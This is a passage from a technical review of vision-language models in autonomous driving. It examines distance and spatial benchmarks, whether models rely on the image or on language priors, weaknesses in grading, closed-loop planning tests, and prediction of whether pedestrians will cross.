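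GPT-4o got the distance right 34.7% of the time, the angle 41.3% and both 18.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got both right only 1% of the time before training on the Tokyo data and 96.3% afterward. A VLM can evidently learn to measure distance from images if its training includes measurements.

It may learn this for only one camera setup, though. Ishihara and colleagues also used the outdoor part of an older test, SpatialRGPT-Bench, where the original Qwen model estimated the direct distance between objects correctly in 33% of cases and the version trained in Tokyo did so in 21%. The older test's reference distances are less reliable because they are estimated from single images, but a developer who changes the cameras would still be wise to test distances again.

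Left-right order is easier to judge than distance. On the same older test, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time about the left-right order of objects, but only 28% of the time about direct distance. Judging left-right order only requires comparing two positions in the picture.

Counting is harder to assess because neither VLADBench nor Drive-P2D, the other large test discussed here, has a separate counting task. A good score on either is therefore weak evidence that a model can count the people at a crossing.

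### Picking out what matters and choosing an action

*DriveSafe* (2026), which trains a model to spot risks and suggest what to do, includes an image for which Qwen2.5-VL failed to mention a car stopped in the ego vehicle's lane. Most objects in a street don't affect what the driver should do next, so a model can describe many of them correctly and still leave out the one that does.

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this step and the ones around it. The benchmark, first released in January 2026 as AutoDriDM, has 6,650 questions about 1,295 front-camera images from nuScenes, BDD100K and the German dataset KITTI. It has two types of question at each of three levels: objects, the whole scene, and decisions. Two experienced drivers labelled each question independently, and a third person settled disagreements.

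The table gives the correct answers for one sample image and the models' scores on the whole test when their prompts contained no worked examples.

| Question | Sample answer | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object matters most? | Traffic light | 67.5 | 62.9 | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| What state is it in? | Green | 73.7 | 74.4 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| What are the light and weather? | Daytime | 92.5 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 65.2 |
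| Which special conditions could affect driving? | Heavy traffic | 46.4 | 25.6 | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| What should the car do? | Drive straight | 57.0 | 49.5 | 54.7 | 40.9 |
| How risky is a given action, such as speeding up? | Moderate risk | 51.9 | 55.1 | 38.2 | 35.5 |
| Average | | 64.8 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 50.0 |

The small Qwen model was nearly as good as GPT-4.1 at finding the most important object, but 16 points worse at choosing the action. The last question has three options, so random guessing would score 33%, and four of the nine open models in the main comparison scored below that.

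Strict marking partly explains the low scores for special conditions. A model may select several options, but a single wrong one reduces the score to zero. One model with 38 billion parameters also interpreted the question as requiring a choice from every category, even when nothing applied, which is an error in reading the question more than in reading the road.

#### Does better perception lead to better decisions?

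Tang and colleagues checked whether the two Qwen models were more likely to choose the right action in images where they had recognised the objects and the scene. They measured this with a correlation, where 1 means a model always got both questions right or both wrong, and 0 means no relationship. Most values were between −0.2 and 0.2.

With a correlation of 0.2, a model would still choose the right action more often when it had found the right object. Suppose it found the right object in 70 of 100 images and chose the right action in 50. It would then be right about the action in about 57% of the images where it had found the object and 35% of those where it hadn't. With no correlation, both figures would be 50%. Many of the measured correlations were closer to zero, and some were negative.

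This doesn't prove that the models ignore the image. They answered each question separately, so they couldn't use earlier answers as models can in *DriveLM*. Some actions are also right for many scenes, so a model can choose correctly after misreading the image. But a developer can't assume that improving object recognition will improve decisions by a similar amount.

Results on about 1,600 questions about high-risk scenes suggest that a model can choose the right action without understanding the scene. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the action score of LLaVA (7 billion parameters) from 21% to 65%, but raised its score for finding the most important object only from 9% to 11%. With the example, Llama (11 billion parameters) got exactly the same action score as LLaVA, 65.34%, so both were probably giving the same answer, such as slowing down, to almost every scene. Over the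 full set of scenes, the example lowered both models' action scores.

Another part of Drive-P2D uses 60 pairs of images that look nearly alike. The small version of LLaVA chose the right action for 45% of the single images but never for both images in a pair. The 72-billion-parameter version got both right 21% of the time, close to the 23% expected if its successes on the two images were unrelated. A model that reacts to the general look of a street tends to give both images the same answer, so it fails on the pair when the right actions differ. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) reports the related problem that models often give plausible answers without relying on the image.

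#### What kinds of error?

Tang and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning, and sorted the faults in it into nine types. The three most common in both Qwen models were:

- Faulty logic, where the model may see the scene correctly but draws a conclusion that breaks traffic rules or confuses cause and effect. This was the most common.
- Missed details, such as a brake light or turn signal.
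- Invented objects or features that aren't in the image.

The other six cover misjudged spatial relations, wrong priorities, too little use of the wider scene, relying too much on either the text or the image, trouble with rare situations, and unstable choices between similar actions such as turning and changing lanes.

Drive-P2D may understate problems with location, because none of its questions require a distance in metres. The sorting is also hard to automate. Tang and colleagues trained a model to do it, and on 180 test cases its labels matched the human ones exactly 65% of the time and were plainly wrong 23% of the time. The tested models also sometimes reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a score based on answers alone would miss.

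### Do newer and stronger models do better?

Most published tests of this kind use open models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, tests five models, the largest of which is Alpamayo 1.5. Models of this size are cheaper to test and closer to what a car can run, but the strongest general models may not make the same mistakes.

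You, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V2X-QA*, tested some newer ones on multiple-choice questions about images from a car and from roadside cameras. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. With the car's view alone, the results were:

| Model | Fixed surroundings | Visible road users | Risk | Prediction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 | 26.0 | 43.0 | 44.5 |
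| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.4 | 56.2 | 20.8 | 38.9 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2 | 59.2 | 40.4 | 46.8 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.5 | 55.1 | 44.5 | 58.9 | 60.8 |

As in Drive-P2D, the models were better at describing a scene than at judging what it meant for the car. GPT-5.2 judged risk no better than chance.

Still, GPT-5.2 probably understands more about road danger than this result suggests. An AI model drafted the reference answers before experts checked and revised them, so some may reflect that model's tendencies. You et al. also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on similar questions from the same dataset, and it scored 95.3, perhaps partly because it learned how this test defines risk. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a driving model from the Qwen family, likewise warns that existing sets of driving questions can obscure a model's real competence.

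GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 appear to have no published scores on VLADBench, Drive-P2D or STRIDE-QA. But *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested both, along with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. The models set the steering and speed from camera images, while a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts.

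Astra finished the course on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way at best, Grok 11% and Sol 6%. In eight of the 11 attempts, the model misread where the lane was at the first turn. Each model had only one series of attempts, and slow responses and limits on the car's steering also affected the results, so the ranking may not be reliable. The errors are still informative because the models had to explain each command.

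#### A wrong answer, step by step

On its second attempt, Sol was in effect asked what the car should do next. The last image showed small coloured cones ahead. Sol commanded the car to drive straight at 1 metre per second for 10 seconds, explaining that the car was "centered between the near green-left and red-right cones". The car drove over a line of cones towards a landscaped island, and the safety driver braked.

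1. Naming: correct. Sol recognised the cones and their colours.
2. Locating: wrong. It took the green cone for the left edge of the lane and the red one for the right edge. The colours had no such meaning, and the lane was somewhere else.
3. Picking out what matters: mostly correct. The cones did mark the lane, though their colours were irrelevant.
4. Choosing an action: wrong, because of the second step. Driving straight would have made sense if the car had been in the middle of the lane.

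Afterwards, Sol correctly identified its reliance on colour as the decisive error. At the start of its third attempt, it wrote that it would ignore the colours and treat the continuous line of cones as the left boundary, but it then sent two commands to drive straight and ended up in the same place.

### How well do people do?

There appear to be no published human scores on the questions in VLADBench, Drive-P2D, STRIDE-QA or V2X-QA. Li and colleagues describe a significant gap between VLMs and human-level driving ability, but they infer it from the models' low scores. Human scores would help show how much of the gap comes from poor answers and how much from ambiguous questions, since two good drivers may well disagree about whether to slow down on a given street. Tang and colleagues had two drivers answer every question in Drive-P2D, but they don't report how often the drivers agreed.

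*Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) directly compares people with models on spatial questions. It has more than 8,600 questions about outdoor scenes that several cameras recorded at once, and people did clearly better than the models. On the cone course, Astra took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to reach the finish. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a person would need well under a minute, though they didn't time anyone.

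## Does it look at the road, or guess from the question?

When a question mentions a ball in the road, a model may answer "slow down" because it found the ball in the image, or because that answer usually follows such a question in its training text. Visual grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on the image. A language prior is a tendency to give the answer that usually goes with the question's wording, whatever the image shows. Either can produce a correct answer, so an ordinary test score doesn't show which one the model relied on. The simplest check is to ask the question again without the image.

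### How to score well without looking

Cars go straight most of the time, so most questions about where a car is heading have the same answer. Xie, Kong and colleagues report in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* that "going ahead" is the right answer to 78.6% of DriveLM's questions about the ego vehicle's next move. In BDD-X, "stop" and "going ahead" cover most of the car's actions.

Suppose a test has 100 such questions. One model always answers "going ahead". Another uses the images and recognises most turns, but sometimes mistakes a bend in the road for a turn.

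| Right answer | Questions | Always "going ahead" | Looks at the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 79 | 79 correct | 58 correct |
| Turn left | 11 | 0 correct | 9 correct |
| Turn right | 10 | 0 correct | 8 correct |
| Accuracy | 100 | 79% | 75% |

The model that never looks wins by four points. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by working out the accuracy for each answer separately and then taking the average. With $K$ possible answers, $n_k$ questions whose right answer is $k$, and $c_k$ of those answered correctly:

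$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

The first model now scores (100 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 33%, and the second scores (73 + 82 + 80) / 3 = 78%. Training on unbalanced data also teaches the shortcut, because always predicting "going ahead" is right about four times out of five.

The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. DriveLM's questions identify an object by camera and position in the image. Xie and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-72B whether an object near the middle of the rear camera's image was turning left, turning right or going ahead. It correctly chose "going ahead" with both the real image and a black one. For the black image, its explanation was that there were "no visible indicators of turning or stopping". With the real image, it placed the car ahead of the ego vehicle, although the question named the rear camera.

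Other questions have nearly the same answer in every scene. One is which actions by the ego vehicle could cause a collision with an object. Given a blurred image, GPT-4o answered that the object "appears to be a vehicle" and that suddenly speeding up or changing lanes could cause a collision. The grader gave this answer 87 out of 100.

#### Graders that can't see the road

Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE-L count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "The car should slow down because a ball is in the road". The answer "The car should speed up because no ball is in the road" shares nine of its twelve words with the reference, in the same order, so it scores 0.75 out of 1 on ROUGE-L. "Brake gently, a child may follow that ball" scores 0.2.

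*Qwen-Drive-1.0* also objects that these measures reward matching the reference wording rather than the quality of the answer. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on DriveLM was well ahead on ROUGE-L but behind GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B when another AI model graded the same answers. They conclude that training had mainly taught it the answer format.

An AI grader can recognise that "brake gently" and "slow down" mean much the same, but it may still reward a good guess. Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade answers without showing it the images. Their marking scheme for open questions about a scene gives 30 of the 100 points for clarity, concision and grammar. GPT-3.5 gave Qwen2-VL-72B's two answers about the rear camera 75 each, even though one of the explanations was made up.

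The grade also depends on what information the grader is given. In one example, an answer got 86 points when the grader had only the marking scheme and the reference answer, 65 when the question was added, and 60 when a description of the object was added as well. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), an entry in a competition for answering driving questions, warns that current measures sometimes assess correctness without checking the answer against the image.

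### What happens without the image?

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench to measure how much models guess. They picked 200 moments from DriveLM so that "going ahead" was less dominant, and made 15 damaged versions of each camera image, with effects such as fog, blur or a dead camera. With six cameras, and counting the clean originals, this gives 19,200 images. The test has 20,498 question-answer pairs and 17 settings: clean images, the 15 kinds of damage, and black images that leave the model with only the text.

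The researchers left out some turns that GPT-4o had missed, such as those where the main clue was a blinking indicator. This makes sense for studying typical cases, but it also removes questions that require a close look at the scene.

The table gives the average score of each of the 12 models over four equally weighted kinds of question: what is in the scene, what other road users will do, how the car should respond, and what it will do next.

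| Model | Clean images | Damaged images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.0 | 51.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 48.0 | 45.8 | 29.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 46.4 | 41.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 43.2 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| DriveLM | 43.2 | 40.9 | 26.6 |
| Phi-3 | 42.1 | 41.8 | 31.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.2 | 34.8 | 20.4 |
| Oryx-7B | 38.2 | 38.0 | 25.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 35.6 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
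| Dolphins | 26.0 | 25.7 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.0 | 21.4 | 21.1 |

Damaged images made little difference to most models, but people's score on the ego vehicle's next move fell from 69.5 to 54.1. GPT-4o scored about as well with no images at all, and its score for how the car should respond fell only from 75.8 to 73.2. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* cautions that stable accuracy on damaged images doesn't necessarily mean a model is reasoning from what it sees.

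Six of the 12 models lost more than ten points when given only the text, so some models evidently needed the images for a good part of their score. Xie and colleagues' statement that the text-only scores are close to the clean ones is true of GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-7B and both versions of LLaVA-1.5, but not of these six.

Multiple-choice questions can be scored without relying on a grader's judgment. When asked whether an object was turning or going ahead, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with images and 59.5% without. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 50% either way because it always answered "going ahead", so using the images gained GPT-4o at most nine points over giving that same answer every time. People scored 93.3% on a sample of the same questions.

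Without images, Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3's from 54.5% to 17.5%. Random guessing among three options would give 33%, so these models may often have declined to answer. DriveBench counts declining as an error, even though a model should decline when it receives a black image, so a large drop can be a good sign.

GPT-4o answered 25.5% of questions about the ego vehicle's next move correctly with images and 24.0% without. These questions have four options, so both scores are about what random guessing would give. Because accuracy with images was already near chance, removing them could hardly lower it, and the comparison can't show whether the model used them.

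#### Noticing bad images without mentioning it

Xie and colleagues also checked whether models can recognise damaged images. When asked directly what was wrong with an image, LLaVA-1.5-13B identified motion effects such as blur 80% of the time, and Qwen2-VL-7B identified weather effects 77% of the time. Average accuracy across all kinds of damage was lower, ranging from 18% for DriveLM to 52% for Oryx. LLaVA-1.5-13B still answered "going ahead" to every question about a moving object, whether or not the image was blurred.

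Xie and colleagues then mentioned the damage in ordinary questions, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, by as much as 14 points. Some models replied that they couldn't determine the object's movement from the image. The researchers conclude that models have some awareness of damage but acknowledge it only when prompted. The direct questions support this better than the altered ones, since a model that reads "camera crash" in the question may decline to answer because of those words alone.

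#### A remedy with tools

A model that can recognise fog can also choose a tool for removing it. Xie and colleagues tried this in a system called Robust Agentic Utilization. They trained a separate image-restoration network for each kind of damage. InternVL2 identifies the damage in the images and selects a network to repair it. An ordinary object detector then detects cars and people in the restored images. The VLM only has to run when conditions change, so its slowness matters less.

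They tested the system with two detectors and six kinds of damage, using the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them:

| Detector | Clean | Damaged | Damaged, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 43.4 | 30.8 | 34.1 |
| BEVFormer | 51.7 | 30.6 | 35.4 |

The scores on damaged images rose by 11% and 16%, recovering about a quarter of what was lost to the damage. This helps the detectors, but the experiment doesn't show that the VLM's own answers depend any more on the image. For future work, Xie and colleagues suggest cleaning the images before a VLM reads them. A small image classifier might also choose the right network without a VLM.

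### Yes, no and "not"

Yes-or-no questions make a model's fixed habits easy to measure. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tests six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 26,788 such questions. The questions cover 520 images, mostly from BDD100K and nuScenes, and 72 of the images have artificial weather. Many questions ask for a driving decision, such as whether to turn on the headlights. A program derived the correct answers from the datasets' existing labels.

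The table shows their main results. The yes–no gap is a model's accuracy when the right answer is "yes" minus its accuracy when the right answer is "no". A model with no bias toward either answer would have a gap near zero. The first four columns of results cover questions about weather, and the last two cover questions about junctions.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Yes–no gap (points) | Accuracy with "not" added (%) | Answers changed by weather (%) | Recognition at junctions (%) | Hazards at junctions (%) |
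|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | +29.5 | 36.6 | 13.4 | 82.1 | 34.0 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | −42.0 | 43.2 | 28.1 | 85.5 | 47.7 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | +2.0 | 48.6 | 39.3 | 78.3 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | −6.2 | 73.4 | 34.2 | 87.0 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | +18.4 | 52.2 | 27.9 | 86.7 | 80.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3 | −7.0 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 87.0 | 52.7 |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same accuracy on weather questions. But PaliGemma did about equally well whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no", whereas SmolVLM was right 86% of the time when it was "no" and 44% when it was "yes". These scores imply that "no" is correct for roughly 54% of the questions, so SmolVLM was only about 13 points more accurate than a program that always answers "no". In a car, SmolVLM's bias toward "no" would lead to missed warnings. Moondream is biased toward "yes", which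 is known as affirmation bias and would lead to false alarms. It got only 37% right on clear daytime scenes, where the correct answer is often that no precaution is necessary.

All six models did better at night than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues take this as a sign that the models associate darkness with answers such as "turn on the headlights" and don't examine the scene. But darkness is easy to see, so a model that does examine the scene could show the same pattern.

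#### What does "not" change?

Gangisetty and colleagues also reversed each question, for example by asking whether headlights are not required. A model that ignored the "not" would give the same answer to both versions, so its accuracy on the reversed questions would be 100% minus its original accuracy.

If the "not" had no effect, Moondream would score about 39.9% and LLaVA-OneVision 21.7%. Moondream scored 36.6%, close to that figure. LLaVA-OneVision scored 44.2%, so the "not" affected its answers some of the time. Qwen2.5-VL lost less than three points. But on a separate set of questions about junctions in nuScenes, even Qwen2.5-VL scored only 56.8% with negation, and the lowest score was 40.6%.

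Some of these errors may come from ambiguity in English. Answering "no" to "Is the pedestrian not there?" can mean either that the pedestrian isn't there or that the pedestrian is. People would probably make mistakes too. In a car, it is safer for engineers to avoid negation in prompts.

#### Recognising things and judging danger

All six models recognised lights, vehicles and pedestrians at junctions fairly well, scoring 78% to 87%, but their scores for judging hazards ranged from 34% to 81%. Three models scored below 50% on hazards, worse than guessing between two answers at random. InternVL3 was much better at judging hazards than the rest, although Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision recognised objects just as well.

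This fits Drive-P2D, where Tang and colleagues found that identifying the right object did little to predict whether a model chose the right action. But the hazard answers counted as correct come from rules that combine several labels, and a careful driver might disagree with some of those answers.

#### Adding weather to the same scene

Gangisetty and colleagues made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of clear daytime scenes, leaving the road and the other road users unchanged. The six models they tested changed their answers 29.2% of the time on average, ranging from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. The researchers consider these rates low and see them as evidence that the models rely too little on the image.

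But the measure counts every change, including those that shouldn't happen. Fog should change the answer to "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" but not to "Is there a pedestrian on the crossing?", unless it hides the crossing. If fog should change 30 of 100 answers, a model that changes exactly those 30 gets the same 30% as a model that changes 30 at random, although on average only nine of the random changes are justified. So 29% could be too low or about right. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but was less accurate on the weather questions than three of the other models.

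Gangisetty and colleagues also replaced images with blank ones. Models often still gave confident driving advice, though they sometimes refused to answer.

### Is this only a problem with small or old models?

Most of these models are small, and even GPT-4o dates from 2024. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six well-known tests of image and video understanding, none of them about driving. Without any images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. In over 60% of cases in a separate experiment, the models described details, including number plates, of images that nobody had given them, without any sign of doubt.

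The 70–80% includes lucky guesses. Random guessing gets 25% on a test with four options per question, so a model that scores 75% with images would keep a third of that score without them by chance. But luck can't explain another result from Asadi and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on the questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat all the large models and the average radiologist. The questions evidently contained patterns that people hadn't noticed.

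Models answered less accurately when they were told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. A developer who tells the model will therefore miss some of the questions that don't need an image, so it's safer to leave the image out without mentioning it.

#### Questions that require looking

Better questions can make guessing less useful. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) contains 5,053 multiple-choice questions about roads in six countries, with wrong options that would be right in another country. For example, drivers may usually turn right at a red light in the United States but not in Japan. The question doesn't name the country, so the model has to work it out from signs, number plates and road markings.

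*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests whether a model can recognize when it has enough evidence to answer a question. Its benchmark, DriveAnswer, includes each question twice, with the same wording and scene. One version includes the images needed to answer, while the other lacks something essential, so the model should decline to answer. For example, a model could determine whether a ball is rolling from several consecutive images, but not from one.

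Without special training, the best model answered 67% of the questions correctly when it had enough evidence. Only 22% of the questions passed the full test, which requires the model to answer the version with enough evidence, decline the version without it, and mark every relevant object or area in the images. The test is strict, since one badly placed box fails the whole question, but the gap shows that measuring accuracy alone can miss many failures.

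Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B on pairs of this kind to answer in one case, decline in the other, and mark the evidence. Its score on the full test nearly tripled, to 63%. The test scenes were new to it, but the types of question were the same as in training, so the model may be worse at declining when a driver or engineer asks a different type of question.

### Does the planned path depend on the images?

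A model that guesses its answers might still use the images when it plans a path. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, examined this in Impromptu-VLA, a driving VLA with 3 billion parameters. It receives one image from a front camera, the ego state and the car's movements over the last three seconds. They left the text unchanged and degraded the visual input in three ways:

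- They replaced the image with random noise or removed it.
- They reduced the detail by lowering the image's resolution or discarding 50–90% of its tokens.
- They kept all the tokens but shuffled their order or positions, so that the model could no longer tell reliably where things were.

In an open-loop test on nuScenes, removing the image raised the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's by 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. None of the other changes raised the error by more than 5.8%. The car's recent motion was enough to predict most of what the driver would do in the next three seconds, which fits KE:SAI's warning about networks that continue the recent motion.

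He and colleagues then ran closed-loop tests in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages dangerous situations, such as a stationary car in the lane. They ran each situation 30 times. A higher score means safer driving:

| Visual input | Safety score | Change | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 1.555 | | 76.6% |
| Random noise | 1.471 | −5.4% | 73.7% |
| No image | 1.328 | −14.6% | 79.3% |
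| Resolution reduced by 90% | 1.066 | −31.5% | 85.0% |
| Half the tokens discarded at random | 1.362 | −12.4% | 81.0% |
| Token positions shuffled | 1.310 | −15.8% | 81.4% |
| Large blocks of tokens shuffled | 1.680 | +8.0% | 73.1% |

The images mattered more here. In one run, the model slowed for a stationary car when given the image but kept driving towards the car without it. A very coarse image was worse than none, possibly because the model misread the remaining detail.

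He and colleagues conclude that driving in a closed loop depends more on vision than open-loop errors indicate. The direction of this result is plausible, but removing the image raised the crash rate by less than three percentage points. The model already crashed in about three-quarters of the runs with a normal image, so its driving had little room to get worse. Shuffling large blocks of the image even improved the score. He and colleagues suggest that the confusing input may have made the model more cautious, but changes of this size may also be partly chance.

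Other driving VLAs seem to rely on their cameras more. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) blanked the camera images of AutoVLA, ORION, *Alpamayo-R1* and Alpamayo 1.5, which moved the planned paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. They also cite a planner that did well without cameras. Impromptu-VLA's path can have moved by at most about 0.64 metres on average, the sum of its errors with and without the image. Part of the difference comes from the time covered, since the Alpamayo models plan 6.4 seconds ahead and He and colleagues measured only three. A path that moves when the cameras are blanked depends on the images, but it could still be a bad path when the cameras work.

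## Can it anticipate pedestrians and traffic lights?

A person at the kerb may step into the road within a second, and a green light may turn red before the car reaches it. A model therefore has to predict what will happen next as well as recognise the person or the light. Researchers have tested VLMs' predictions far more often with pedestrians than with traffic lights.

### Will this person cross?

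In crossing-intention prediction, a model typically sees about half a second of video with a box drawn around one pedestrian and must predict whether that person will be crossing about a second later. The name is slightly misleading, because the correct answer depends on what the person did, not what they intended.

Useful cues to whether a pedestrian will cross include where they are looking, whether they lean or turn towards the road, and how close they stand to the kerb. The speed of the approaching car matters too, since people are more likely to step out in front of a car that is slowing down.

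Most studies use two datasets of video from ordinary cars, JAAD and PIE. JAAD has 346 short clips. PIE has nearly ten times as many frames and records the car's speed, but *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) notes that all of it comes from clear weather in Toronto. Many researchers report results on JAAD-beh, a subset of JAAD with 686 pedestrians who crossed or looked as if they might. It leaves out people who were simply walking by.

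A model predicting whether a pedestrian will cross can miss someone who does or raise a false alarm about someone who doesn't. A miss can lead to a collision, while a false alarm usually leads to needless braking. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so it helps to look at each separately.

### From GPT-4V to Gemini 2.5 Pro

The first VLMs tested on this task were general chatbot models with no extra training. In *Seeing Beyond Frames*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on JAAD-beh and collected earlier results. The table also includes ADAPT, a newer specialised model from *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026). The specialised models were trained only for this task.

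| Model | Year | Accuracy | Crossing pedestrians missed | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 2023 | 57% | 46% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 67% | 35% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 73% | 31% | 4% |
| MultiRNN (specialised) | 2018 | 61% | 14% | 36% |
| PIT-Block (specialised) | 2022 | 70% | 7% | 29% |
| ADAPT (specialised) | 2026 | 74% | 8% | 24% |

GPT-4V and GPT-4o received separate still frames. Gemini received a continuous clip and information on whether the car was speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed. When Gemini predicted that someone would cross, it was almost always right. But it missed nearly a third of the people who did cross, about four times as many as PIT-Block or ADAPT missed.

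The accuracies are also less comparable than they look. If $c$ is the share of pedestrians who crossed, $A$ the accuracy, $m$ the share of crossers missed and $w$ the share of alarms that were false, then

$$c = \frac{1 - A}{m + (1 - m)\,\dfrac{w}{1 - w}}$$

For PIT-Block this gives 0.30 / 0.45, so about 67% of the pedestrians crossed. The same calculation gives about 80% for Gemini (0.27 / 0.34) and 48% for GPT-4o. Either the models were tested on different samples, or the researchers averaged the scores differently. If 80% of the people in Gemini's sample did cross, a program that always answered "crossing" would have been more accurate than Gemini, though it would have raised a false alarm for everyone who waited.

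The example that Zambare and colleagues print is fairly easy. Gemini predicts that a pedestrian who has stepped onto the marked crossing will cross because "they have already initiated the action". Recognising that someone has started to cross is useful, but a glance or a shift in posture would give the car more warning.

### Telling the model what to look for

In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) examined how much the prompt matters. They wrote 13 versions of each kind of prompt, had ChatGPT rephrase them over 40 rounds, and kept the versions that worked best with GPT-4V on 365 practice clips.

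| What the best prompt contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's role and a plain question | 54% |
| An instruction to look at posture, limbs and body orientation | 62% |
| The same, plus the car's speed as a number | 64% |
| The same, plus the car's speed in words | 70% |
| The same, plus how the speed changed over a stated time | 72% |

The reported gain from speed and timing is up to 19.8% in the paper's abstract and 12.5% in its conclusion. In the table, adding speed and timing to the posture prompt raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 16%.

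With the best prompts, GPT-4V scored 74% on JAAD, up from 57% in the 2023 study, but it still missed 35% of the people who crossed. Better prompts seem to have helped about as much as switching from GPT-4V to Gemini 2.5 Pro. On PIE, all seven specialised models matched or beat GPT-4V's 81%, although Azarmi and colleagues write that the larger VLMs consistently beat specialised models. The best specialised model, PIP-Net, scored 91% and missed 16% of the people who crossed, while GPT-4V missed 28%. The predictions were also for only about half a second ahead, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres in that time.

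Giving the model the car's speed raises another problem. A human was driving in these recordings, and a human driver who slows down has often already judged that the pedestrian will cross. Some of the gain may therefore come from inferring the driver's prediction from the car's speed. A self-driving car's speed can't provide this information, because the car slows down only after its own software has decided to.

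The best prompts broke the task into steps, such as first observing the person's distance from the road and then their movements, but this doesn't always help. In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models virtual-reality video from a pedestrian's own viewpoint and asked whether the pedestrian would cross or yield in the next second. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 63% of the time when it answered directly, but only 57% or 59% when it reasoned in writing first, which took seven to eleven times as long. Always answering "yield" would have scored 57%. Training helped much more, raising a 2-billion-parameter model from 59% to 78%, compared with 73% for a specialised model. Adding data on the pedestrian's gaze and movement improved the result further. A car's camera can only estimate gaze from outside, so that last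 gain may not carry over to driving.

### Pedestrians at night

PIE has no night-time footage, and only three of JAAD's clips show night scenes. For *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) therefore collected night-time dashcam video from six cities. They asked ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five people about 115 pedestrians, 32 of whom crossed. Each clip shows the two seconds before the person did or did not start to cross.

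| | Correct (of 115) | Crossers caught (of 32) | False alarms (of 83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 101.4 | 27.4 | 9 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 91 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 17 | 31 |
| Always answering "no" | 83 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT missed about a third of the people who crossed, more than twice the human rate. Gemini missed nearly half and was less accurate overall than a program that always answers "no".

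Darkness may not be the main reason. Takken and You didn't run the same test on daytime clips. They also joined each city's clips into one video, with a black screen before each clip showing the number of the pedestrian to watch. A model could therefore fail by following the wrong person. Each city had few crossings, so the differences between cities are unreliable. For example, ChatGPT got all 20 Tokyo clips right, but the pedestrian crossed in only four of them.

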